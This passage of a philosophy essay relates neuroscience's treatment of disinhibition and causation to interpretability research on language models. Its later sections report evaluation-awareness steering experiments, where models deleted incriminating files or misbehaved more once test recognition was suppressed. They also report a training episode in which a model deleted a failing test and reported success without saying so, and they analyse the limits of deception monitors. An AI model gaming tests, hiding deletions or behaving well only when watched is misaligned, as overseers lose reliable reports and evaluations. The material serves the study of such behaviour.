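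Experiments on avoidance give mixed support for the release account. In *Basal Ganglia Output Controls Active Avoidance Behavior* (2016), exciting the SNr stopped mice from avoiding a harmful event after a warning signal, and inhibiting the SNr produced avoidance even without the signal. Both results fit the account. The subthalamic nucleus excites the SNr, so silencing the nucleus should also make avoidance easier. *A forebrain hub for cautious actions via the midbrain* reports that silencing the nucleus instead suppressed avoidance in six mice, although they still escaped once the harmful event began.

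Release from inhibition therefore seems to explain some movements and some pathways, but the evidence does not support treating the SNr as a single gate that opens whenever an animal moves.

### Inhibiting the inhibitors in cortex

Pyramidal cells are the main excitatory neurons of the cortex. About 15% of the neurons in rodent cortex are inhibitory interneurons, which neuroscientists classify by the molecules they contain. Parvalbumin (PV) cells inhibit pyramidal cells near the cell body, and somatostatin (SST) cells inhibit their dendrites, the branches that receive input. Vasoactive intestinal peptide (VIP) cells mainly inhibit other interneurons:

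VIP ⊣ SST ⊣ pyramidal

Pi and colleagues tested this arrangement in the auditory cortex in 2013. According to *Hearing in Complex Environments*, activating VIP cells briefly suppressed SST cells and, to a lesser extent, PV cells. Some neurons that respond to tones then responded more strongly. Reinforcement signals also strongly activated VIP cells while animals performed a tone discrimination task, so this disinhibition also occurs in ordinary behaviour.

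Letzkus and colleagues described a related circuit for fear learning in 2011. When an animal hears a tone and receives a shock, the shock activates interneurons in the outermost layer of the auditory cortex. These interneurons inhibit PV cells, which releases pyramidal cells from inhibition while the animal learns to fear the tone. *Disinhibition, an emerging pharmacology of learning and memory* identifies the outermost-layer interneurons as VIP cells, but *Prefrontal Disinhibition in Social Fear* identifies them only by their layer, so this circuit should not count as independent evidence about VIP cells.

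The same cell type can be a preventer in one circuit and a double preventer in another. *Prefrontal Disinhibition in Social Fear* describes experiments by Cummings and Clem in which SST cells promoted fear by inhibiting PV cells. The effect disappeared when the experimenters activated both cell types together. As in the walking test, restoring the preventer (here, the PV cells) removed the double preventer's effect.

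Newer work also suggests that VIP cells are less distinctive in their influence on other interneurons than they seemed. *Cell-type-specific inhibitory circuitry from a connectomic census of mouse visual cortex* found two kinds of cell that specialise in inhibiting interneurons, one targeting SST cells and the other targeting PV-like basket cells. *Cortical PV and VIP interneurons similarly influence SST neuron output* reports that PV cells affect SST cells about as much as VIP cells do.

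Releasing pyramidal cells from inhibition does not always help learning. *Inhibition of Pyramidal Neurons in the Basal Amygdala Promotes Fear Learning* reports that inhibiting these cells in the basal amygdala improved fear learning, while inhibiting them in the neighbouring lateral amygdala impaired it.

### Permissive and instructive causes

Neuroscientists describe what a disinhibitor does in different terms, which imply different claims. *Basal Ganglia Output Controls Active Avoidance Behavior* says that inhibiting the SNr "suffices to drive avoidance". Falasconi and colleagues write that SNr neurons "license" movements and that movement requires them to pause. Ruan and Yin call SNr activity an "instructive signal".

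| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Y needs X | Y does not occur when an experimenter prevents X |
| X drives Y | Y occurs when an experimenter produces X without the usual trigger |
| X gates or permits Y | Y occurs when X and another input are both present, but not when either is present alone |
| X instructs Y | Different values of X produce different forms of Y while other inputs stay the same |

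A small example shows why the second and third claims are easy to confuse. Suppose a movement neuron receives excitation c from the cortex and inhibition s from the SNr, and its activity is max(0, c − s). With c = 3 and s = 4, it is silent. Removing the inhibition raises its activity to 3, but would do nothing if c were 0, so removing the inhibition only permits the movement. In an awake animal, c is rarely zero, so an experimenter who silences the SNr will often see movement and may conclude that the silencing drove it. To show that silencing the SNr only permits movement, the experimenter must also remove the excitation.

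The bicuculline experiment came close to this test. The flash, not the drug, determined when the collicular neurons briefly responded, which suggests that the loss of inhibition played a permissive role. But baseline firing also rose without a flash, so the loss of inhibition had some effect by itself. Falasconi and colleagues found that the timing between an SNr neuron's pause and its target's response varied. They suggest that the excitation comes from elsewhere, including the cortex.

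Many permissive connections can together be instructive. Suppose the cortex drives eight movements equally, and a different SNr neuron suppresses each one. Each pause only permits one movement, but which neuron pauses determines which movement occurs. Whether the SNr is permissive or instructive therefore depends on whether we are explaining why the animal moved at all or why it made that movement rather than another.

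Ruan and Yin's best evidence for an instructive role is that a 12.5-millisecond burst of SNr activity changed the speed and path of a reach. They could also predict the position of the paw from the activity of SNr neurons. Báez‐Cordero, Ortega‐Romero and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Abstract Representation of Movement Parameters in Basal Ganglia Output* that SNr firing in rats follows the position and velocity of a movement. But such correlations could also arise if the SNr received a copy of commands from other regions. Experimenters would have a stronger case if they could impose different patterns of SNr activity and predict the path each would produce.

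The distinction can also be applied to language models. Recognition in Claude 3.5 Haiku looks mostly permissive, because raising it on the Batkin question led the model to answer but did not determine which sport it named. The sports features seem to be instructive, and a researcher could confirm this by holding recognition steady and swapping the basketball features for the tennis features.

### Sudden silencing and permanent lesions

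Suddenly silencing a brain region can disrupt a skill that survives the region's destruction. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing the motor cortex with muscimol injections severely disrupted the presses in five rats. But rats with permanent lesions of a much larger area could still perform the skill at their first test, 5 to 10 days later. One rat underwent both procedures and showed the same difference.

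Otchy and colleagues compared the effects of silencing and destroying Nif, a region of the zebra finch brain that excites HVC, which is essential for song. Five finches sang within about 20 minutes of muscimol injections into Nif, but their songs resembled the unstructured sounds of young birds. Five others with Nif lesions sang almost normally when they first resumed singing two days later, so they could not have relearned the song through practice.

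To see what happened in between, the researchers recorded from HVC after destroying Nif on one side. HVC's activity dropped sharply, then recovered over several hours. The song was back to normal by the second day. These results come from only 4 of 11 birds, because the lesions in the others were too small. In a simulation, HVC recovered in a similar way if its neurons became more excitable when they lost input.

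Nif thus seems to have supplied background excitation that HVC needed, but not the pattern of the song. An experimenter who only silenced Nif might conclude that it stores part of the song, while one who only examined birds days after a lesion might conclude that it does nothing.

Early lesions of the superior colliculus may have misled researchers in the second way. The lesions mainly delayed eye movements, which was surprising because many collicular neurons fire before such movements. According to *Using perturbations to identify the brain circuits underlying active vision*, researchers reassessed the region's role after Hikosaka and Wurtz silenced it temporarily with muscimol. A result is more convincing when lesions and temporary silencing both produce it. *A forebrain hub for cautious actions via the midbrain* reports that lesions and sudden silencing of the subthalamic nucleus both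 nearly abolished avoidance after a warning signal.

Silencing some neurons can also activate others. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment on hippocampal cells that had been active in a place where animals received cocaine. When experimenters silenced those cells, a previously quiet group became active, and the animals lost their preference for the place. The change in behaviour could have come from the silenced cells, the newly active ones or both.

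### When exciting inhibitory cells lowers their activity

In a circuit with strong feedback, exciting inhibitory cells can leave them less active than before, which neuroscientists call a paradoxical response. Let E be the activity of a group of excitatory cells, I the activity of a group of inhibitory cells, and h the extra drive that an experimenter gives to the inhibitory cells. In an invented circuit, activity settles where both of these equations hold:

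E = 2E − I + 2

I = 3E − I + h

| Extra drive h | E | I |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 1, with E held at 4 | 4 | 6.5 |

The extra drive first raises I, which lowers E. The excitatory cells then send less excitation to the inhibitory cells, and this loss of 3 outweighs the added drive of 1. The effect requires the excitatory cells to excite each other strongly. If the weight on E in the first equation were 0.5 instead of 2, the extra drive would raise I. The effect also requires feedback, because I rises when the experimenter holds E fixed.

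This complicates tests of disinhibition. If PV cells fire less during a task, an observer might conclude that VIP cells are inhibiting them, when something is actually exciting the PV cells. Recording the pyramidal cells helps, because disinhibition should make them more active, whereas in this example their activity, E, falls.

### Which of these problems affect ablation

A paradoxical response of this kind cannot occur within a single pass through a transformer. Computation runs from earlier layers to later ones, so extra input to a feature cannot loop back and reduce that feature's own activity. Feedback is possible across tokens, because the text the model has generated becomes part of its input. If a researcher steers a refusal feature throughout a long reply, the feature's activity at the end may therefore reflect this feedback as well as the direct effect of the steering.

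A model does not recover gradually during a run either, because its weights stay fixed. A researcher could ablate a feature and then train the model further, but any recovery would come from learning, which Otchy and colleagues took care to exclude in their animals.

The sudden loss of background input does have a counterpart. Suppose a later feature D is computed from two earlier ones, N and S:

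D = max(0, N + S − 3)

N is 2 on every input, and S is 2 when a name is famous and 0 otherwise, so D is 1 for famous names and 0 for the rest. Setting N to zero makes D zero for every name, as if N had carried the information about fame. Setting N to its mean of 2 changes nothing. Like Nif, N provides steady input that a later component needs, but that component gets its information elsewhere. Comparing zero ablation with mean ablation can reveal this kind of dependence, although a silent preventer can make the two differ for other reasons.

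Compensation by backup components also occurs in models, but researchers can deal with it much more easily there because they can hold every backup at its original value. Experimenters on brains often cannot control individual cells separately.

### How neuroscientists use the word "cause"

Neuroscientists often call disinhibitors causes. Kravitz and colleagues conclude that the direct pathway has a "causal role" in starting movement, although its cells act by inhibiting other inhibitory cells. *Cognitive-motor interactions of the basal ganglia in development* says more cautiously that striatal activity enables movement but "does not directly cause" it. The two descriptions are compatible if striatal activity is an indirect cause. Skow could also accept striatal activity as a cause, because the striatum stops output neurons that are already inhibiting their targets.

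This usage is weak evidence against Dowe. *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals* describes how experimenters usually reason. They silence a group of neurons and, if behaviour suffers, conclude that the group is causally involved. By that standard, a causal role just means that behaviour depends on the neurons. Dowe accepts such dependence and calls it quasi-causation, so no result of this kind could refute him.

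It does weaken one of his explanations for why people call double preventers causes, which is that they often do not know a mechanism contains a prevention. That may be true of people who pull triggers or, as in Schaffer's example, use muscles to move their fingers. But neuroscientists who study the direct pathway know that both connections are inhibitory, and they still call its role causal.

Dowe can still reply that neuroscientists seldom need his distinction. They distinguish permissive from instructive causes when their experiments require it, but this differs from his distinction between quasi-causes and genuine causes. Nif excites HVC, so it has the kind of physical connection Dowe requires, but its role in song seems to be permissive. Pauses in SNr neurons act only by removing inhibition, but which neurons pause may determine which movement an animal makes.

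## Explaining why a model did not do something

When a mouse presses a lever, an experimenter can look for the neurons that released the movement, but when it doesn't press, there is no movement to trace back. The cue may have excited nothing, output neurons may have kept inhibiting the press, or the mouse may have done something else. The same difficulty arises when a language model does not refuse a harmful request or does not misbehave in a safety test.

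### Choosing a contrast

Lipton argues in *Making a Difference* that people who ask why something happened often want to know why it happened rather than something else, which he calls the foil. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years. It does not explain why India had a famine when another country with the same drought did not, but a lack of food reserves might. Roughly, the explanation is a cause of the event that has no counterpart in the foil. Paresis is a late complication of untreated syphilis, so Smith's untreated syphilis explains why he rather than Jones developed paresis if Jones did not have syphilis, but not if both men had it.

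Lipton does not discuss neural networks, but his account extends to a missing output. The foil can be another output on the same prompt. Recognition helps explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Basketball" rather than apologising, but not why it answered "Basketball" rather than "Tennis", because the sports features determine which sport it names.

The foil can also be another prompt on which the missing output occurred. Claude apologises when asked about Batkin, but not when asked about Jordan or when it completes the bare sentence about Batkin. In the toy circuit, the Jordan and Batkin questions push on R equally, so the difference between them is whether the name is recognised. The name is unrecognised in both the bare sentence and the Batkin question, so the difference there is the push on R.

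A bare sentence about Jordan differs from the Batkin question in both ways, with a push of 0 and K at 3. Restoring the push to 4 on its own leaves R at 0, and so does ablating K on its own. The apology returns only after both changes. Lipton leaves open how his account should treat cases with several differences, but in a network a researcher can test the changes separately and then together.

Lipton also explains why a foil is useful. Asking why the model did not apologise partly means asking what would have been different earlier if it had. There are too many possible answers, such as weaker recognition, a stronger push or a lower score for the answer. A foil narrows them by holding fixed whatever the two cases share. Ideally, we would compare a case with itself in a possible world where the effect is missing. Nobody can observe that world, so Lipton treats comparing two cases as a substitute.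 In a network, researchers can come close to that ideal comparison by running the Jordan question again with only K changed. They still need the Batkin question, or a good guess, to know that K is worth changing.

### Undriven, suppressed or outcompeted

A missing output, like an inactive feature, can be undriven (nothing pushes towards it) or suppressed (something cancels the push). It can also be outcompeted (the features that would produce it are active, but a different output scores higher). In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the missing apology after the bare sentence was probably undriven, the missing refusal in the Karpathy case was suppressed, and the missing sport name in the Batkin case was outcompeted.

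The toy circuit can produce all three if the question's push (q) and the answer's score can vary. R is max(0, q − 2K), and the apology's score is still 2R.

| Why the apology is missing | q | K | R | Apology score | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undriven | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Suppressed | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Outcompeted | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 9 |

The model answers in every row, and R is silent in two of them. Interventions tell the rows apart:

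| Why the apology is missing | Set q to 4 | Set K to 0 | Lower the answer's score by 2 | Set R to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undriven | apology, 8 to 5 | answer, 5 to 0 | answer, 3 to 0 | apology, 8 to 5 |
| Suppressed | answer, 5 to 0 | apology, 8 to 5 | answer, 3 to 0 | apology, 8 to 5 |
| Outcompeted | answer, 9 to 8 | answer, 9 to 8 | apology, 8 to 7 | answer, 9 to 8 |

Steering R itself restores the apology whether R was undriven or suppressed, so to distinguish the two cases the researcher has to change what feeds into R. The size of the change also matters, because lowering the answer's score by 6 would let the apology win in every row, even where the apology's score is 0.

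Sometimes an output is both partly suppressed and outcompeted. With q = 4, K = 1 and an answer score of 5, the apology scores 4 and loses. Ablating K raises the apology's score to 8, so it beats the answer 8 to 5. Lowering the answer's score by 2 also lets the apology win, 4 to 3. Since either change restores the apology, it would be a mistake to look for a single reason it was absent.

### A refusal that came late

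Lindsey and colleagues investigated why Claude 3.5 Haiku did not refuse a harmful request until it had begun to comply. Attribution graphs leave out inactive features, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge, so the graphs showed what produced the model's first words but not why the refusal features were inactive.

The researchers used a direct version of the request, which the model refused immediately, as a baseline. They then looked for features related to harmful requests or refusals on the prompt where the refusal came late. Two candidates were active, but only at about 30% and 10% of the maximum they reached on the baseline prompt. This suggests that the features received too little input, although partial suppression would also produce weak activity.

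Comparing the two prompts also suggested that one feature was missing from the chain that normally leads to a refusal. When Lindsey and colleagues activated it at 10 times the level it reached later in the same reply, features for harmful requests became active and the model could refuse immediately. Steering with more general features on the same topic raised the probability of refusal from almost zero to 6%, but never made it the most likely outcome. This shows that the specific feature mattered and that activating related ones was not enough.

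The experiment resembles setting q to 4 in the undriven row. But a strong enough push can also overcome suppression. In the suppressed row, the apology returns once q exceeds 8.5, so setting q to 40 would produce an apology in either row. Steering at 10 times strength therefore does not fully rule out suppression. Adding up the positive and negative contributions to the refusal features would help show whether they were suppressed or undriven. The steering also produced a refusal only when the researchers let the attention patterns change, whereas their graphs hold those patterns fixed.

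The reason a model does not refuse can change within one reply. Slightly later in the reply, the features that had signalled the danger on the baseline prompt reached roughly 80% of their baseline activity, but the probability of starting a refusal was only about 5%. The signal was mostly present by then, and the model did not refuse because another continuation was more probable. An explanation should therefore specify the token as well as the prompt.

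### When recognising a test prevents misbehaviour

When a model does not misbehave, that also needs explaining. If it behaves well in a test only because it recognises that it is being tested, the result is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to such recognition (Fortune, 2025).

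Anthropic investigated the question by steering. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's report on its tests of the new model, describes 100 invented scenarios that gave the model an opportunity to do something clearly wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. The model said it might be in a test in over 80% of them and misbehaved in none.

The researchers then inhibited directions in the model's activations related to being tested. Some were dictionary features, including one for fake or suspicious content. Others were contrastive vectors, which come from subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another. For example, one prompt states that the AI is being tested in a simulated conversation, and the other states that it is talking with a user.

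Inhibiting any of these directions made the model mention tests less often. Inhibiting some of them also increased misbehaviour, to as much as 8–9%, but the rate for most was between 0 and 5%. Inhibiting ten random dictionary features at the same strength reduced these mentions less and produced no misbehaviour. The earlier Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios without steering.

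On the dependence view, recognising the test had been preventing misbehaviour in the scenarios where the model misbehaved once that recognition was inhibited. The experimenters were double preventers, like Billy when he shot down Enemy. If the model met a similar situation in real use and did not take it for a test, the absence of recognition could be a cause of misbehaviour, as the absence of K is a cause of the apology about Batkin.

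In one scenario, the model refused to delete incriminating files without mentioning a test. When the researchers inhibited the contrastive vector for testing, it deleted them. This suggests that recognising a test can prevent misbehaviour even if the reply doesn't mention the test. But the steered model did not discuss the deletion at all, whereas unsteered models that misbehave in such scenarios usually discuss what they are doing. The steering may therefore have caused the deletion by impairing the model's reasoning instead.

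The model still behaved well in the other 91 or more scenarios after the inhibition, perhaps because nothing was driving misbehaviour, because something else was also preventing it, or because a better response scored higher. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, misbehaviour rose from 0 to a few percent, but in a test about financial crimes it stayed at 0.

### Later models and the limits of the method

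Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.5, after removing parts of the training that it suspected made models more aware of being tested. In automated audits, where another model sets up scenarios and responds to the replies, inhibiting the vectors modestly increased misbehaviour. Random features had similar but weaker effects, so some of the increase probably came simply from disturbing the model. On tests of sycophancy and of cooperation in deceiving users, inhibiting some of the vectors improved the model's behaviour.

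In February 2026, Anthropic tried four contrastive vectors on Claude Opus 4.6, and one moderately increased misbehaviour in the audits. Control vectors, made from pairs of sentences about something unrelated, such as a train arriving at or leaving a station, had substantially smaller effects. Misbehaviour stayed near zero in three other tests, on blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. In April 2026, Anthropic reported moderate increases in misbehaviour in audits of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with the largest effect on cooperation with human misuse. Deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10.

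Unless the steering removed the recognition, the results near zero are not evidence that recognition made no difference. Anthropic checked whether it did for Opus 4.6 on the blackmail test, using an activation oracle, a tool that interprets a model's activations in words. Anthropic sampled 50 tokens from each reply and counted the model as aware if the tool's output for any of them mentioned being tested. With steering, the model almost never said it was being tested, but unspoken awareness remained fairly common.

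Steering can also reduce the model's recognition of a test too much, as with K = −1 in the earlier comparison of circuits, and cause misbehaviour that simply failing to recognise the test would not. It would be better to set the recognition to its level in matched conversations with real users.

Too much steering can hide misbehaviour as well as create it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) steered open models towards recognising tests and found that Qwen3-32B gave empty responses at some combinations of layer and steering strength. Steering models away from recognising tests can cause the same problem. An empty response contains no misbehaviour, so a researcher who counted it as good behaviour would underestimate the effect of steering. Anthropic excluded garbled replies from its analysis of Sonnet 4.5.

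Anthropic raises another possible explanation for its Opus 4.6 results. Considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, inhibiting this consideration would make the model more cooperative with harmful requests, but the same consideration would also protect it in real use. Recognition would still be a preventer, but the experiment would exaggerate the difference between tests and deployment.

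Anthropic took 1,000 unsteered replies from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 and looked at those that did not mention a test. The activity of four test-related features only weakly predicted whether these replies were good or bad. This makes it more likely that recognising a test has some effect in ordinary runs, and less likely that it explains most of the model's good behaviour.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also reported a null result, on a different measure. Suppressing awareness of the evaluation did not increase measured self-preservation bias in either of the two steered models. The question may still be harder to avoid with more recent models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use, although the effects on behaviour had so far been modest. In Claude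 Mythos 5, Anthropic found significant awareness of tests and reasoning about grading, some of it unspoken.

### What a silent feature can show

If a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, researchers have to look at its activations. They may then argue that because no deception feature was active, the model was not deceiving anyone. The strength of this argument depends on how likely it is that such a feature would have been active if the model had been deceiving someone.

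One premise is that the dictionary has a feature for this kind of deception. The dictionary that Anthropic used to investigate Opus 4.5 had about 3 million features and described the activations at a single layer. An episode from the training of Mythos Preview suggests that even a large dictionary can miss something relevant. The model had to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion.

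Anthropic used an activation verbaliser, which describes activations in words, and found references to a grader on about 10% of the tokens. The dictionary showed features for rule breaking but none for awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusted the verbaliser and suspected that the dictionary was too small. That is plausible, because the instructions mentioned a reward for passing the tests, so the model could easily have represented grading. But Anthropic did not test whether this hidden awareness affected what the model did.

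The argument also needs sensitivity, meaning that the feature is usually active when the model deceives. Researchers can estimate this from cases in which they know the model is deceiving, for example because they told it to. The estimate may be too high, since instructed deception could activate a feature that spontaneous deception does not. The conclusion also depends on the cut-off below which a feature counts as silent. In the case that Lindsey and colleagues studied, a researcher who ignored activity below 40% of the baseline would have called both refusal candidates silent.

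Finally, the deception must not arise through a mechanism that the researcher isn't monitoring. The deception could depend on another layer, on the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, or on a drop in the activity of an honesty feature. In the last case, a search for active deception features would miss the cause.

A feature can also give false alarms. In Opus 4.5, a feature for fraud and deception was active during harmless roleplay, such as when a user practised customer service. If a feature is often active when the model is honest, its activity is weak evidence of deception. Its inactivity is also slightly less reassuring, because it is inactive in fewer honest replies.

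An invented example combines these premises. Let p be the probability of deception before looking at the features, d the probability that the feature is active if the model is deceiving, and f the probability that it is active if the model is honest. By Bayes' rule,

P(deception | silence) = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose p is 10% and f is 5%. The dictionary has a 50% chance of covering this kind of deception. If it does, there is a 75% chance that the deception takes a monitored route, and if the deception takes one, there is an 80% chance that the feature is active. Then d = 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.3.

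| Chance of activity if deceiving (d) | Probability of deception after silence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 10% |
| 30% | 7.6% |
| 90% | 1.2% |

When d equals f, silence is no evidence at all. At 30%, it barely changes the estimate, even though 80% sensitivity sounds high.

Looking at more replies may not help much. Suppose the model deceives either in all of ten replies or in none, the feature gives no false alarms, and there are no unmonitored routes. There is again a 50% chance that the dictionary lacks the right feature. If the dictionary has it, the feature is active on 80% of deceptive replies, independently each time. Seeing no activation on one reply lowers the probability of deception from 10% to 6.3%. Seeing none on all ten lowers it only to 5.3%, because a feature missing from the dictionary is missing every time. A different kind of tool could lower the probability further. If it would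 detect such deception 60% of the time, whether or not the dictionary had the feature, and it also found nothing, the probability would fall to about 2%.
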